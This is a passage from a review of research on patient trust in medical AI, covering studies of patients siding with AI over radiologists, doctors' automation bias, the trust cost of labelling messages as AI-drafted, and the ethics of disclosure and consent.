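- When the radiologist advised waiting but the AI wanted an immediate scan, 47.9% followed the radiologist.
- When the radiologist wanted an immediate scan but the AI advised waiting, 64.5% followed the radiologist.

The radiologist said the same thing in the first three reports, so the AI's warning alone accounts for the radiologist's drop of about 15 percentage points. The warning also lowered the radiologist's overall rating from 7.45 to 6.82 out of 10. The radiologist gained nothing when the AI agreed, so these results don't support the hope that software will reassure patients by confirming the doctor's opinion.

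Madanay and colleagues conclude that patients may trust AI over the doctor when the AI finds more than the doctor does and recommends more aggressive care. Caution could explain the result just as well. Participants sided with the AI more often when its reading was more serious than the radiologist's, but they also mostly followed the radiologist when the radiologist's reading was more serious. As with the chest-pain advice in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, they may have thought it safer to check. Nobody told them how accurate either reader was, so they had little other basis for choosing.

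The finding that radiologists are not penalized for wanting more tests than the AI is weaker than it looks, because no participant saw a radiologist recommend an immediate scan with no AI involved. If 75% would have followed that advice, the AI's disagreement did make people less likely to follow it, and the experiment could not detect this. The average also combines opposite reactions. People who generally want everything possible done approved of the more aggressive radiologist, while people who prefer to avoid treatment disapproved.

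In earlier discussions run by Stroud and colleagues, most of the American heart patients said they would not think less of a doctor who disagreed with AI if the reasons made sense. The radiologist in the lung experiment gave a different measurement but did not explain why the AI was wrong. Ruth might accept that the retinal software had reacted to a smudge if her doctor showed her the smudge. Without such an explanation, a doctor who correctly dismisses a false alarm may lose the patient's confidence. Madanay and colleagues fear that doctors will therefore feel pressure to go along with the AI, which would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies and weaken the oversight that patients want.

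### Does the doctor catch the errors?

Respondents in the rash experiment learned only that a clinician was "present during the visit", not whether the clinician would check the AI's answer. Some may have wanted a check on the diagnosis, while others may have wanted someone to answer questions or prescribe a cream. The 18.4 points do not distinguish between these reasons or measure whether a clinician makes the diagnosis more accurate.

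A doctor's oversight improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose the retinal software is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients. If a doctor corrects 30 of those errors but wrongly overrules the software for 40 other patients, 60 patients end up with a wrong result. Patients may feel safer with the doctor involved, but 10 fewer of them would have received a wrong result from the software alone.

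Much of the research is about whether AI improves doctors' performance, and it often does. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of cancer imaging. Without AI, clinicians found 66% of cancers and correctly cleared 82% of people without cancer. With AI, they found 79% and cleared 87%. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of them with cancer, that would mean 13 more cancers found and 45 fewer false alarms. The studies varied so much that the overall difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, it only supports giving doctors AI. Finding out whether AI needs the doctor requires a comparison with AI working alone.

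*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone outperformed physicians at diagnosing written cases, but giving physicians access to it made little difference to their scores. Among the 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

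In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by changing how doctors and AI work together. They built a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. In a trial with 70 physicians, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis and 90% in the summary. Its score did not differ significantly from that of either group using AI, so there is no sign that adding a doctor improved on the AI alone, although a trial this size could miss a small effect in either direction.

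Doctors using a more recent model still wrote lower-scoring treatment plans than many AI systems working alone in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The paper used 100 real cases in which a GP or other generalist had written to a specialist for advice, and specialists had rated the benefit or harm of each possible action. In a randomised study, 101 US generalists wrote plans with and without GPT-5.4, and their plans were better with it. But they often left out useful suggestions from the AI and worked with it only briefly, exchanging fewer than two messages per case on average.

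The same study contains the best argument for keeping the doctor. If the doctors had added the good AI suggestions they ignored, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' own plans and the AI's, so the doctors must have had good ideas that the AI missed. Following the AI's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than four-fifths of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. These are hard to catch on review because the doctor has to notice what is missing.

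Doctors also fail to catch visible errors. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment was harsh because the first ten suggestions were all right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A good commercial product should err less often, which would reduce the total harm but might also make doctors less watchful for the remaining errors.

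Training in AI does not seem to stop doctors from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the errors were in three of the six cases, and the first group scored 84.9% on average while the second scored 73.3%. If those three cases account for the whole difference, the second group scored about 23 points lower on them. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. A simulated study of 223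 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did make that comparison. Correct advice helped them greatly, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

The arrangement that patients trust more may not be the most accurate one, at least while the AI is usually right. Schaffernak and colleagues' participants liked having the doctor form an opinion before looking at the AI's, which should also make the doctor harder to sway. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who saw it second. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that accuracy rose substantially with either order. The doctor's independence should matter more where the AI is often wrong.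 Nearly all of these trials used written cases or stored images. A doctor who can examine the patient and ask another question has information that the software lacks, and might catch more.

A doctor who adds nothing to the accuracy of a diagnosis can still explain it, treat the patient and answer for mistakes, and patients have good reason to want those things. But they may be wrong to believe that a diagnosis is safer because a doctor signed it. That belief also does harm where doctors are scarce. Bracic and colleagues point out that a strong preference for a clinician limits how far AI can extend care to places that lack one. If Ruth's clinic can screen her eyes only when someone qualified to overrule the software is present, she may have to make the three-hour journey to the specialist or go without the test.

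## What happens to trust when patients are told AI was used?

Everyone in the rash experiment knew that the clinic used AI. Bracic and colleagues point out that their results depend on this, and real patients often don't know. Ruth's portal message, for example, does not mention the AI that drafted it. If the clinic added a line about the AI, the advice would stay the same, so any change in Ruth's trust would come from that line.

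In most research on disclosure (telling patients about the use of AI), researchers keep the advice or the doctor the same and randomly vary what people hear about AI. Trust usually falls a little when researchers mention AI, but the size of the fall varies, and trust rose in a few experiments.

### The same advice under three labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two online experiments with 2,280 people. The first included people of about 60 nationalities, and the second used a sample that matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same four patient questions, about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, and the same answers. Some participants were told that a doctor had written the answers, some that an AI chatbot had, and some that a doctor and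 AI had produced them together. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them.

People rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought a doctor had written it alone. In the first experiment, the gap between the doctor and AI labels was small for both reliability (d = 0.28) and empathy (d = 0.27). The gap was similar when the label named both a doctor and AI (0.29 for reliability and 0.26 for empathy). Ratings of how easy the advice was to understand hardly changed. In the UK experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had contributed to it (d of at least 0.31).

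At the end of that experiment, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Among participants who saw the doctor label, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for the AI label and 22.9% for the joint label. Chance could explain these differences. Saving a link takes almost no effort and may show only curiosity, but it was the experiment's only measure of behavior rather than stated opinion, and the AI label did not deter participants from doing it.

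### A doctor who mentions AI

In January 2025 the same team tested what people think of the doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults invented advertisements for family doctors, like those on billboards or social media. The advertisements differed only in whether they mentioned AI and what the doctor used it for. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5:

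| AI use in the advertisement | Trustworthiness | Competence | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 3.88 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.66 | 3.71 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.66 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.61 | 3.58 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Doctors were rated lower on every measure when any of the three uses of AI was mentioned. The differences between the three uses could be due to chance. The effects on trustworthiness were fairly small (d between 0.26 and 0.32), and doctors who used AI still scored well above the midpoint of the scale.

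Oddly, mentioning administrative AI lowered the doctor's trustworthiness rating by 0.22 points, almost as much as mentioning diagnostic AI did, even though paperwork software does not diagnose anyone. Most Americans in Ohio State's 2024 poll were comfortable with AI that takes notes. People may accept such software when a pollster asks about it but have doubts about a doctor who advertises it. Reis and colleagues call the advertisements somewhat artificial.

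Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, found a larger drop. In June 2024 they asked 1,762 US adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to Doctor M, who had average experience. One group read nothing about AI, and another read that Doctor M did not use it. The other two read that Doctor M used AI "such as ChatGPT", moderately or extensively, to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to seek help was 0.50 in the group that read nothing about AI, 0.63 when the doctor did not use it, 0.34 with moderate use and 0.30 with extensive use.

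Moderate use lowered Doctor M's rating by about 0.64 points when converted to a five-point scale, while willingness to book fell by 0.29 to 0.46 points in the advertisement study. The mention of ChatGPT may explain part of the difference, because a patient could reasonably doubt the judgement of a doctor who relied on a general chatbot in 2024. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Doctor M.

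Chen and Cui's main analysis overstates the penalty. It compares the two groups whose doctor used AI with the other two groups combined, and finds a gap of about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. But roughly a quarter of that gap comes from participants rating Doctor M higher for avoiding AI. Comparing the AI groups with the group that read nothing about AI is a better measure of what a clinic loses by mentioning it.

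The drop was similar across age, sex, education and political party, although Chen and Cui had expected Republicans to react more strongly. It was smaller among people who often used AI themselves. This does not show that using AI makes people more tolerant of a doctor who uses it, because people who like AI are also more likely to use it, as the Danish survey found. The drop also seemed larger among people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly, which is strange because frequent users tended to rate their knowledge highly too (the correlation was 0.61). This result is less certain and could easily be due to chance (P = 0.08), so it needs no explanation yet, but Chen and Cui suggest that such people either know more about the limits of chatbots or overestimate what they know.

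### Better replies, less welcome labels

Experiments with identical advice don't test whether AI improves the advice, which matters to patients. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) varied both the text and the label. It surveyed members of the patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina in late 2023, and 1,455 responded.

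Over three weeks, members received three invented exchanges in which a patient wrote to a doctor about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Either doctors or GPT-3.5 had written the reply. Doctors checked the AI's replies for accuracy but changed very little. Each reply came with a statement that the doctor had written it, that AI had written it, or no statement at all. The researchers assigned these labels regardless of who had written the reply, so some labels named the wrong author.

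Patients preferred the AI's replies to the doctors', rating them 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for feeling cared for on a 5-point scale. But regardless of who had written a reply, labelling it as AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as the doctor's and by 0.09 points compared with no label. These differences were small in practice, as 78% were satisfied with replies labelled as AI, 82% with those labelled as the doctor's and 81% with unlabelled ones.

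Cavalier and colleagues found no interaction between author and label, meaning that the AI label lowered scores by about as much on an AI's reply as on a doctor's. The two effects can therefore be added. An AI reply gains 0.30 points for its text and loses 0.13 when labelled as AI, so it should still score about 0.17 points higher than a doctor's reply labelled as a doctor's. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.28. The sum would be wrong if the study was too small to detect a real interaction.

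These replies came from a 2023 model. Current models are far more capable, so the AI text's advantage may have grown. The respondents were older and better educated than the rest of the committee, and they rated messages about someone else's health.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same split between text and label, but with a different net result. They gave 142 people, most of them under 25, six answers to health questions. Each person read answers only from health professionals or only from GPT-4, and rated them on a 13-item trust scale. Half of the answers were labelled as professional and half as AI. The table shows each combination's difference from a human text with a human label in both studies, in points on a 5-point scale. The Duke figures are sums of the separate effects, while the others are differences between observed averages.

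| Who wrote the text | Label | Duke study, satisfaction | Sun and colleagues, trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0 | 0 |
| Human | AI | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| AI | Human | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| AI | AI | +0.17 | −0.14 |

The AI's text was good enough to make up for its label in the Duke study but not in the study by Sun and colleagues, partly because Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers about as long as the professionals'. The AI replies at Duke tended to be longer and more detailed than the doctors', which may be largely why patients liked them. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study also saw both labels in turn, which may have drawn attention to the difference. Satisfaction and trust are also different outcomes, since a patient can enjoy a long, warm message without believing it more.

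Whether an openly labelled AI message pleases patients more therefore depends on what they would receive otherwise. If Ruth's nurse would send only two hurried lines, Ruth could easily be happier with a full reply drafted by AI, even with the label. But if the nurse would write a careful reply, the label might reduce Ruth's satisfaction by more than the AI's draft improves it.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 40 people and tracked their eyes, heart rate and skin temperature. Eye movements and pupil size varied with the label, so the label seems to have affected how people read the text as well as how they rated it. These measures are hard to interpret, though, because someone may look longer at a text out of interest or suspicion.

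### Why the label costs trust

Surprise may partly explain the loss of trust. Patients at Duke were about equally satisfied with messages labelled as written by a doctor and messages with no label, which suggests that they assume a person wrote the message, without thinking about it, until they learn otherwise. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) studied trust in people and organisations that disclose their use of AI, mostly outside medicine. It concludes that disclosure draws attention to the work and raises doubts about whether using AI is a proper way to do it. Trust fell even when people already knew about the AI, so surprise is not the only cause.

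If surprise matters, the penalty should shrink as labels become routine. Cavalier and colleagues think patients may get used to AI replies, and the smaller penalty among Chen and Cui's frequent AI users is consistent with that. Most of this evidence, however, comes from people's first reactions to a label. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on research into AI and clinical communication, calls for studies of how disclosure changes trust over time.

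Patients may also see AI as a sign of low effort. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found in an experiment that readers trusted the quality of a text equally with or without an AI label, but thought a writer who had used AI was less qualified and had made less effort. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* similarly reports that people who learned AI had produced an advertisement saw it as low-effort, and that the share who clicked on it fell by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products, where customers pay partly for someone's work.

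Medical care may resemble a handmade product in this respect, because patients can take a doctor's time as evidence that the doctor cares. This would explain why Reis and colleagues found lower ratings for empathy and why even administrative AI hurt the doctor's ratings. Patients can also question a doctor's effort when a machine disagrees with the doctor. In a Pennsylvania State University study described in MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026), participants had a session with "Dr. Alex", an AI-powered doctor, and learned whether an AI chatbot agreed with the recommendation. Disagreement made Dr. Alex seem lazier and agreement raised confidence, but only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike.

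Doubts about competence probably contribute too. Doctors who advertised AI were rated 0.14 to 0.27 points lower on competence, and patients may suspect that these doctors need the help or will follow the software blindly. But if fear of wrong advice were the main cause, the label should do more harm when a mistake would be more serious. At Duke, it did about as much harm on a message about a refill as on one about a possible cancer. Sun and colleagues likewise found no clear difference between general health information and advice on treatment. Both studies might have missed a modest difference.

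The last explanation is that participants heard about the AI but not about any benefit. The advertisements did not say that administrative software would free the doctor to spend more time with patients, and Doctor M never explained what ChatGPT was for. People had to supply their own reasons, which Reis and colleagues suggest may have included over-reliance on AI, less contact with the doctor, loss of privacy and higher costs. None of these experiments compared the four explanations directly, so their relative importance is unknown.

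### Changing the wording

Softer wording does not seem to prevent the loss of trust. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

Human review did not help in the 2024 experiments by Reis and colleagues either. They cite another study in which a more specific promise, that humans would keep the power to decide, increased people's trust in a combination of human and AI. That study compared the combination with and without the promise, so it does not show that the promise restores trust to the level of a human alone.

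Some clinics name the person responsible. UC San Diego Health tells patients who receive AI-drafted messages that software generated part of the text and that a named physician reviewed and edited it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*. Patients then know whom to ask and whom to hold responsible, a common concern in interviews. The label experiments did not test whether a name works better than the words "a doctor".

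Cavalier and colleagues asked the Duke patients to rank five possible statements, and 893 replied. The shortest, "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", was the most popular, with 33% ranking it first. Duke has decided to use it. Patients may like it because it is brief, or because it discloses less. It avoids the term "AI" and credits Dr. T. with writing a message that software may have drafted almost entirely. A patient who later learned how little Dr. T. had written might not consider the statement honest. The ranking measures which statement patients prefer to read, not how much they trust a message that carries it.

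A label that reads like a warning can make trust less well calibrated. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes an experiment in which 433 people rated social media posts about topics such as heart health and food safety. Some posts carried an alert that the content had been "detected as being generated by AI", which made true posts seem less credible but often made false ones seem more credible. Patients might react differently to a message from their own clinic, but a label that only says AI was used still wouldn't help them tell whether the message is correct.

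Information about accuracy might be more useful. *The transparency dilemma* found that disclosing AI use reduced trust less, but still reduced it, among people who thought AI was highly accurate. These people may have been more favourable to AI from the start, so the finding does not show that giving patients an accuracy figure would have the same effect.

Patients want to be told more than that AI was used. In focus groups reported in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, participants wanted to know what the AI had contributed, how accurate it was and what it could not do. Many wanted to hear this before the clinic used it. One wanted "the opportunity to think about it" before seeing the doctor. epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026) similarly advises doctors that patients may be more comfortable if the benefit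 is clear, the doctor explains the AI's role and the doctor remains responsible. This advice is plausible, but requests made in focus groups are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the explanation patients receive.

### When openness raises trust

In the second eye-clinic experiment by Schaffernak and colleagues, participants read step-by-step explanations of how the doctor reached a decision, which varied in whether and how the doctor used AI. Telling people about AI raised their trust by about a third of a point. Average trust was 5.17 out of 7 when the doctor used no AI, 5.51 when AI highlighted features of the retinal images and the doctor made the diagnosis, and 5.54 when the doctor also examined the images before looking at the AI's version.

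Trust was below the level without AI, at 4.87, only when the doctor saw an AI-suggested diagnosis alongside the images. An advertisement that mentions AI "for diagnosis" could describe any of these arrangements, and some readers may have imagined the least trusted one.

The evidence that descriptive AI increases trust is not yet firm. In the team's first experiment, trust was only 0.09 points higher with descriptive AI than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants in both experiments also averaged about 25 years old, much younger than most people with diabetic eye disease or glaucoma.

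An Ohio University experiment seems to contradict the label studies more directly. *Transparency is vital for AI usage in health care, patient-provider relationship* (Semancik, 2026) reports that Gaurav Bansal, Vic Matta and Kevin Diaz-Ordonez gave scenarios about AI in primary care to 655 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants trusted both the doctor and the AI more when the doctor was more open about using it. Being open meant, for example, discussing how the doctor used AI and how much he or she relied on it for a diagnosis, rather than explaining the algorithm.

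The two sets of results can both be right because the studies made different comparisons. Reis and colleagues compared a doctor whose advertisement mentions AI with one whose advertisement doesn't, and most readers probably assumed that the second doctor did not use it. In the Ohio experiment, the doctor always used AI but was more or less open about it. Suppose Ruth would rate her trust at 3.9 for a doctor without AI, 3.8 for one who uses AI and explains how, and 3.6 for one who uses it and is vague. Mentioning AI would then lower her trust if she had assumed the doctor didn't use it, but explaining how it is used would raise her trust if she already knew about it.

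The effect of disclosure on trust therefore depends on what a clinic's patients already believe. If they assume that a person wrote every message, disclosure will probably reduce their trust in the clinic a little. If they know or suspect that the clinic uses AI, they have already formed an opinion, and an explanation is more likely to improve it.

The Ohio team also found that trust stagnated or fell when the AI was more accurate. Bansal suggests that patients fear a doctor with very accurate software will stop thinking independently, which fits LaRosa and Danks's worry that patients will see doctors as button-pushers. The finding appears to conflict with the rash experiment, where accuracy had the largest effect. But respondents there were choosing between visits in which AI made the initial diagnosis, so more accurate AI meant a better visit. The Ohio participants were judging a doctor,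 and better software is not necessarily a reason to think more highly of the doctor using it.

Matta calls the accuracy finding "a huge deal", while Bansal warns against concluding that accuracy is unimportant in medical AI. Bansal's caution is justified because the finding comes from one set of scenarios about primary care and conflicts with better evidence that patients value accuracy.

### When patients find out for themselves

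Leaving out an AI label avoids a loss of trust only while patients don't find out that AI was used. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person disclosed it themselves. Someone who is exposed also appears to have hidden their use of AI.

The medical evidence on how patients react when they discover undisclosed AI use consists mostly of individual cases. Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation into therapists who secretly used ChatGPT and similar tools, including to write messages to clients. One client said of a therapist, "He was taking what I was saying and putting it into ChatGPT." This complaint is partly about confidentiality, so dislike of AI does not explain all the anger in such cases. Patients who found out and did not mind would also be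 less likely to come to a reporter's attention.

Suspecting that a message involved AI can lower people's opinion of the sender, even if the suspicion is never confirmed. *Generative AI as Third Agent* describes a study, outside health care, of the short replies that messaging software suggests. People who thought their partner was using these replies found the partner less cooperative and less friendly. When they did not know that AI was involved, they judged the partner to be more cooperative. As patients learn that clinics use AI for messages, they may begin to suspect it in messages that a doctor wrote alone. If a clinic never labels its messages, patients cannot tell which ones involved AI.

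Not telling patients about AI could preserve more trust than telling them if few enough found out. Suppose a label lowers every patient's trust by 0.1 points, while discovering hidden AI lowers it by 0.5 points. Silence would then preserve more trust on average only if fewer than one in five patients found out. These figures are invented, since no study cited here has measured how much discovery lowers trust in a clinic. The example also leaves out whether the clinic owes patients the information regardless of its effect on trust.

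It also understates the risk of not telling patients, because they don't find out independently of one another. A patient who spots an AI's phrasing may tell nobody, but a leaked policy or a local news report could reveal all at once that AI was used in thousands of messages. The clinic would then lose the trust of nearly all its patients, including those whose messages a nurse had checked line by line.

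## Should patients be told, asked for consent or offered a human instead?

A clinic may lose some trust by telling patients that it uses AI, but it may owe them this notice anyway. It may also owe it to them to ask for their consent, which means giving them a real chance to refuse, or to offer a human alternative, which means having a person do the task for those who refuse. A clinic can provide one of these without the others, so an argument for notice does not by itself justify requiring consent or a human alternative.

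### What each duty gives a patient

If a poster in the waiting room mentions the ambient scribe, a patient can decide not to talk about her drinking and can check the note for mistakes afterwards, but she can't stop the recording. She can refuse it if the doctor asks first and accepts a no. Someone then has to write the note, and if the clinic has set aside no time for that, she gets a shorter conversation or a less detailed record.

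If Ruth is told that AI reads her scan, she can ask whether the doctor also looked at the photographs. If she is asked for consent, she can refuse the software, but the nearest specialist is three hours away, so without an alternative she may be choosing between the software and no test. The clinic could send the photographs to a specialist elsewhere to read without AI, probably at extra cost and after some delay. Having a doctor review the software's answer would not give her that alternative, because the software may already have influenced the doctor.

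Some patients care more about being told that AI is used in their care than about being able to opt out. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils in an American hospital network. On a 5-point scale, average agreement was 4.48 with informing all patients about AI in their care and 3.33 with letting patients opt out. The respondents volunteer to advise hospitals, 20 were White and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree, so their answers are weak evidence of what patients in general want.

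### Why clinics might owe patients notice

One argument for telling patients about software appeals to autonomy, because software can contain value judgements that a patient would make differently. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to make it better. Thresholds raise the same problem. Suppose the retinal software recommends a specialist only for patients whose risk of disease is above 20%, and it puts Ruth's at 15%. She might gladly make the journey at that risk, but she can't ask what the threshold is if she doesn't know about the software.

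On these grounds, *Data over dialogue* (2025) defends a duty to tell patients when AI recommends treatment. It also cites risks to safety and privacy, and a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning that the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed. Patients cannot use that right unless they are told that AI is involved.

Clinics have more power than patients, which strengthens the case for telling patients when AI is used. The clinic chooses the software, knows when it is running and keeps the record, while the patient sees almost none of this and needs the doctor's help. Even an honest request for consent can put pressure on her. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025), a physician asks, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" This is a reason to tell patients before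 the visit, when they can refuse without an awkward conversation.

Telling patients about the AI can also help them catch errors. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) cites a Welsh health board's warning that scribes can confuse "does" with "does not". If the note records that Ruth does take her evening tablets when she said she doesn't, she may be the only person to notice. This argument is strongest for the scribe, because Ruth knows what she said. She can't check a photograph of her retina, though she can ask for a second look.

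In American law, doctors must disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) summarises an article by law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, who cite evidence that many patients would think differently about AI-guided care. In recent surveys, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified.

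Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and her co-authors think the purpose of notice should be settled first. *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems* (Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet, 2025) proposes three: notifying patients about their care, educating them and promoting trust, and meeting the standards for informed consent. The purpose determines what a clinic has to do. A poster can notify a patient about an AI scribe, but it can hardly teach her what mistakes the scribe makes, and it doesn't show that she agreed to its use.

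### Why some ethicists reject a general duty

Hatherley argues that doctors do not wrong patients by using AI without telling them. The argument covers only software that informs a doctor's decision and does not change after approval, so it does not apply to autonomous AI. It also leaves open whether telling patients would be better.

Doctors already rely on many things they don't mention to patients. Hatherley quotes the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, whose examples include vague memories of a medical school lecture and the outcomes of a physician's last 30 patients. Stein and colleagues reply that AI is harder to explain than these sources, has inconsistent evidence of benefit, typically prompts an action instead of just giving information, and almost always reaches doctors without their asking. These differences are slight for some tools. An automatic heart-trace reader with a long record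 of accuracy is closer to a textbook than to a new program that tells the doctor whom to treat, so the reply supports telling patients about some AI tools but not all.

The two sides also disagree about how much patients' wishes count. Stein and colleagues give patients' stated desire to know more weight than hypothetical worries about disclosure. Hatherley answers that preferences alone cannot create a duty to disclose. He argues that many patients in a homophobic society might refuse a gay doctor, but doctors would not therefore have to disclose their sexuality. This example counts against relying on preferences alone, but it is a weaker argument against telling patients about AI, because the software may have produced part of the diagnosis, while a doctor's sexuality has no bearing on it.

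Hatherley also wrote that there was no evidence of people avoiding doctors who use algorithms, as opposed to the algorithms themselves. Experiments by Chen and Cui and by Reis and colleagues have since provided some. Hatherley further argued that a reasonable patient would not be put off, because aversion to algorithms is irrational. That argument does not cover patients who are put off for other reasons, such as objecting to a company holding their photographs.

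Hatherley argues, against Ploug and Holm, that a right to refuse any use of AI would be too broad. Patients have rational concerns about how insurers manage care too, but nobody thinks this entitles them to refuse managed care. A right to refuse AI would also require hospitals to keep a second set of equipment without it, even if the AI gave better results. This is a good objection to offering a human alternative for every tool, but not to notifying patients, since a clinic can tell them about AI built into a scanner even if nobody can switch it off.

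The most serious objection is that disclosure could shift responsibility to patients. Hatherley says clinics should restrict or stop using unsafe software, and that asking patients to accept the risk lets hospitals and developers avoid blame for harm they should have prevented. Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London take a similar view of consent but do not reject it. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they hold that AI must meet standards of safety, effectiveness and equity before it makes sense to ask which choices belong to patients. This seems the better conclusion. A signed form does not make software more accurate for patients with cataracts, but even well-tested software carries some risk, and surgeons explain the risks of operations that have been standard for decades.

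Notices can also fail to inform patients. In Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London describe forms so long that patients rarely read or understand them. Patients often sign them on arrival and must either accept everything or go elsewhere. Mello and colleagues likewise warn that disclosing every tool could overwhelm patients and erode trust. Among the doctors Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed about AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer, some saw telling patients as respect for their autonomy, while others questioned its value. The risk of overload is a reason to choose notices carefully rather than give none.

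### Tying the duty to risk and to what patients can do

Mello's teaching slides, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, present the choice as "Ask, tell, or neither?" Mello and colleagues propose basing it on two considerations. The first is the risk of physical harm, which depends on the tool, how likely its errors are to reach patients and how severe the result would be. The second is whether patients can do anything useful with the information, such as opting out or behaving differently.

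The same slides describe an invented hospital tool that scans 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse if the risk of sepsis reaches 25%. The tool misses sepsis in Mr. Park, whose usual readings were abnormal after surgery, and he dies. Although the risk is extreme, a bedside notice would probably not have saved him, because he could not have monitored himself. He needed the hospital to know where the tool was weak and the nurse to keep watching. The scribe usually poses less physical risk, but the patient can refuse it, ask for a pause or correct the note.

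When a clinic does tell patients, Mello recommends covering six points: that the clinic uses AI, what the AI does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the organisation thinks the AI improves care, how the organisation monitors the AI, and what choice the patient has. Duke's sentence about "automated tools" covers little more than the first point.

Stein and colleagues propose three levels of communication, which they base partly on interviews with 20 of the council members.

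| Level | What the clinic does | What the patient does | Suitable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Gives written notice, for example on a website | Nothing | Low-risk, reliable tools |
| Assent | Tells the patient before using the AI | Agrees or refuses | Ambient scribes and other tools of intermediate risk |
| Informed consent | Discusses risks, benefits and alternatives | Consents or refuses | Autonomous or other high-risk tools, and tools of intermediate risk that are dangerous to refuse |

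Stein and colleagues argue that refusing a scribe adds no clinical risk, because the doctor can write the note. Refusing a therapy chatbot shown to improve treatment for major depression could leave the patient worse off, so that patient needs the fuller discussion. Under their scheme, autonomous retinal software would require informed consent. Software that assists a doctor could require less, unless doctors tend to accept its answers without much thought, in which case Stein and colleagues would treat it as nearly autonomous.

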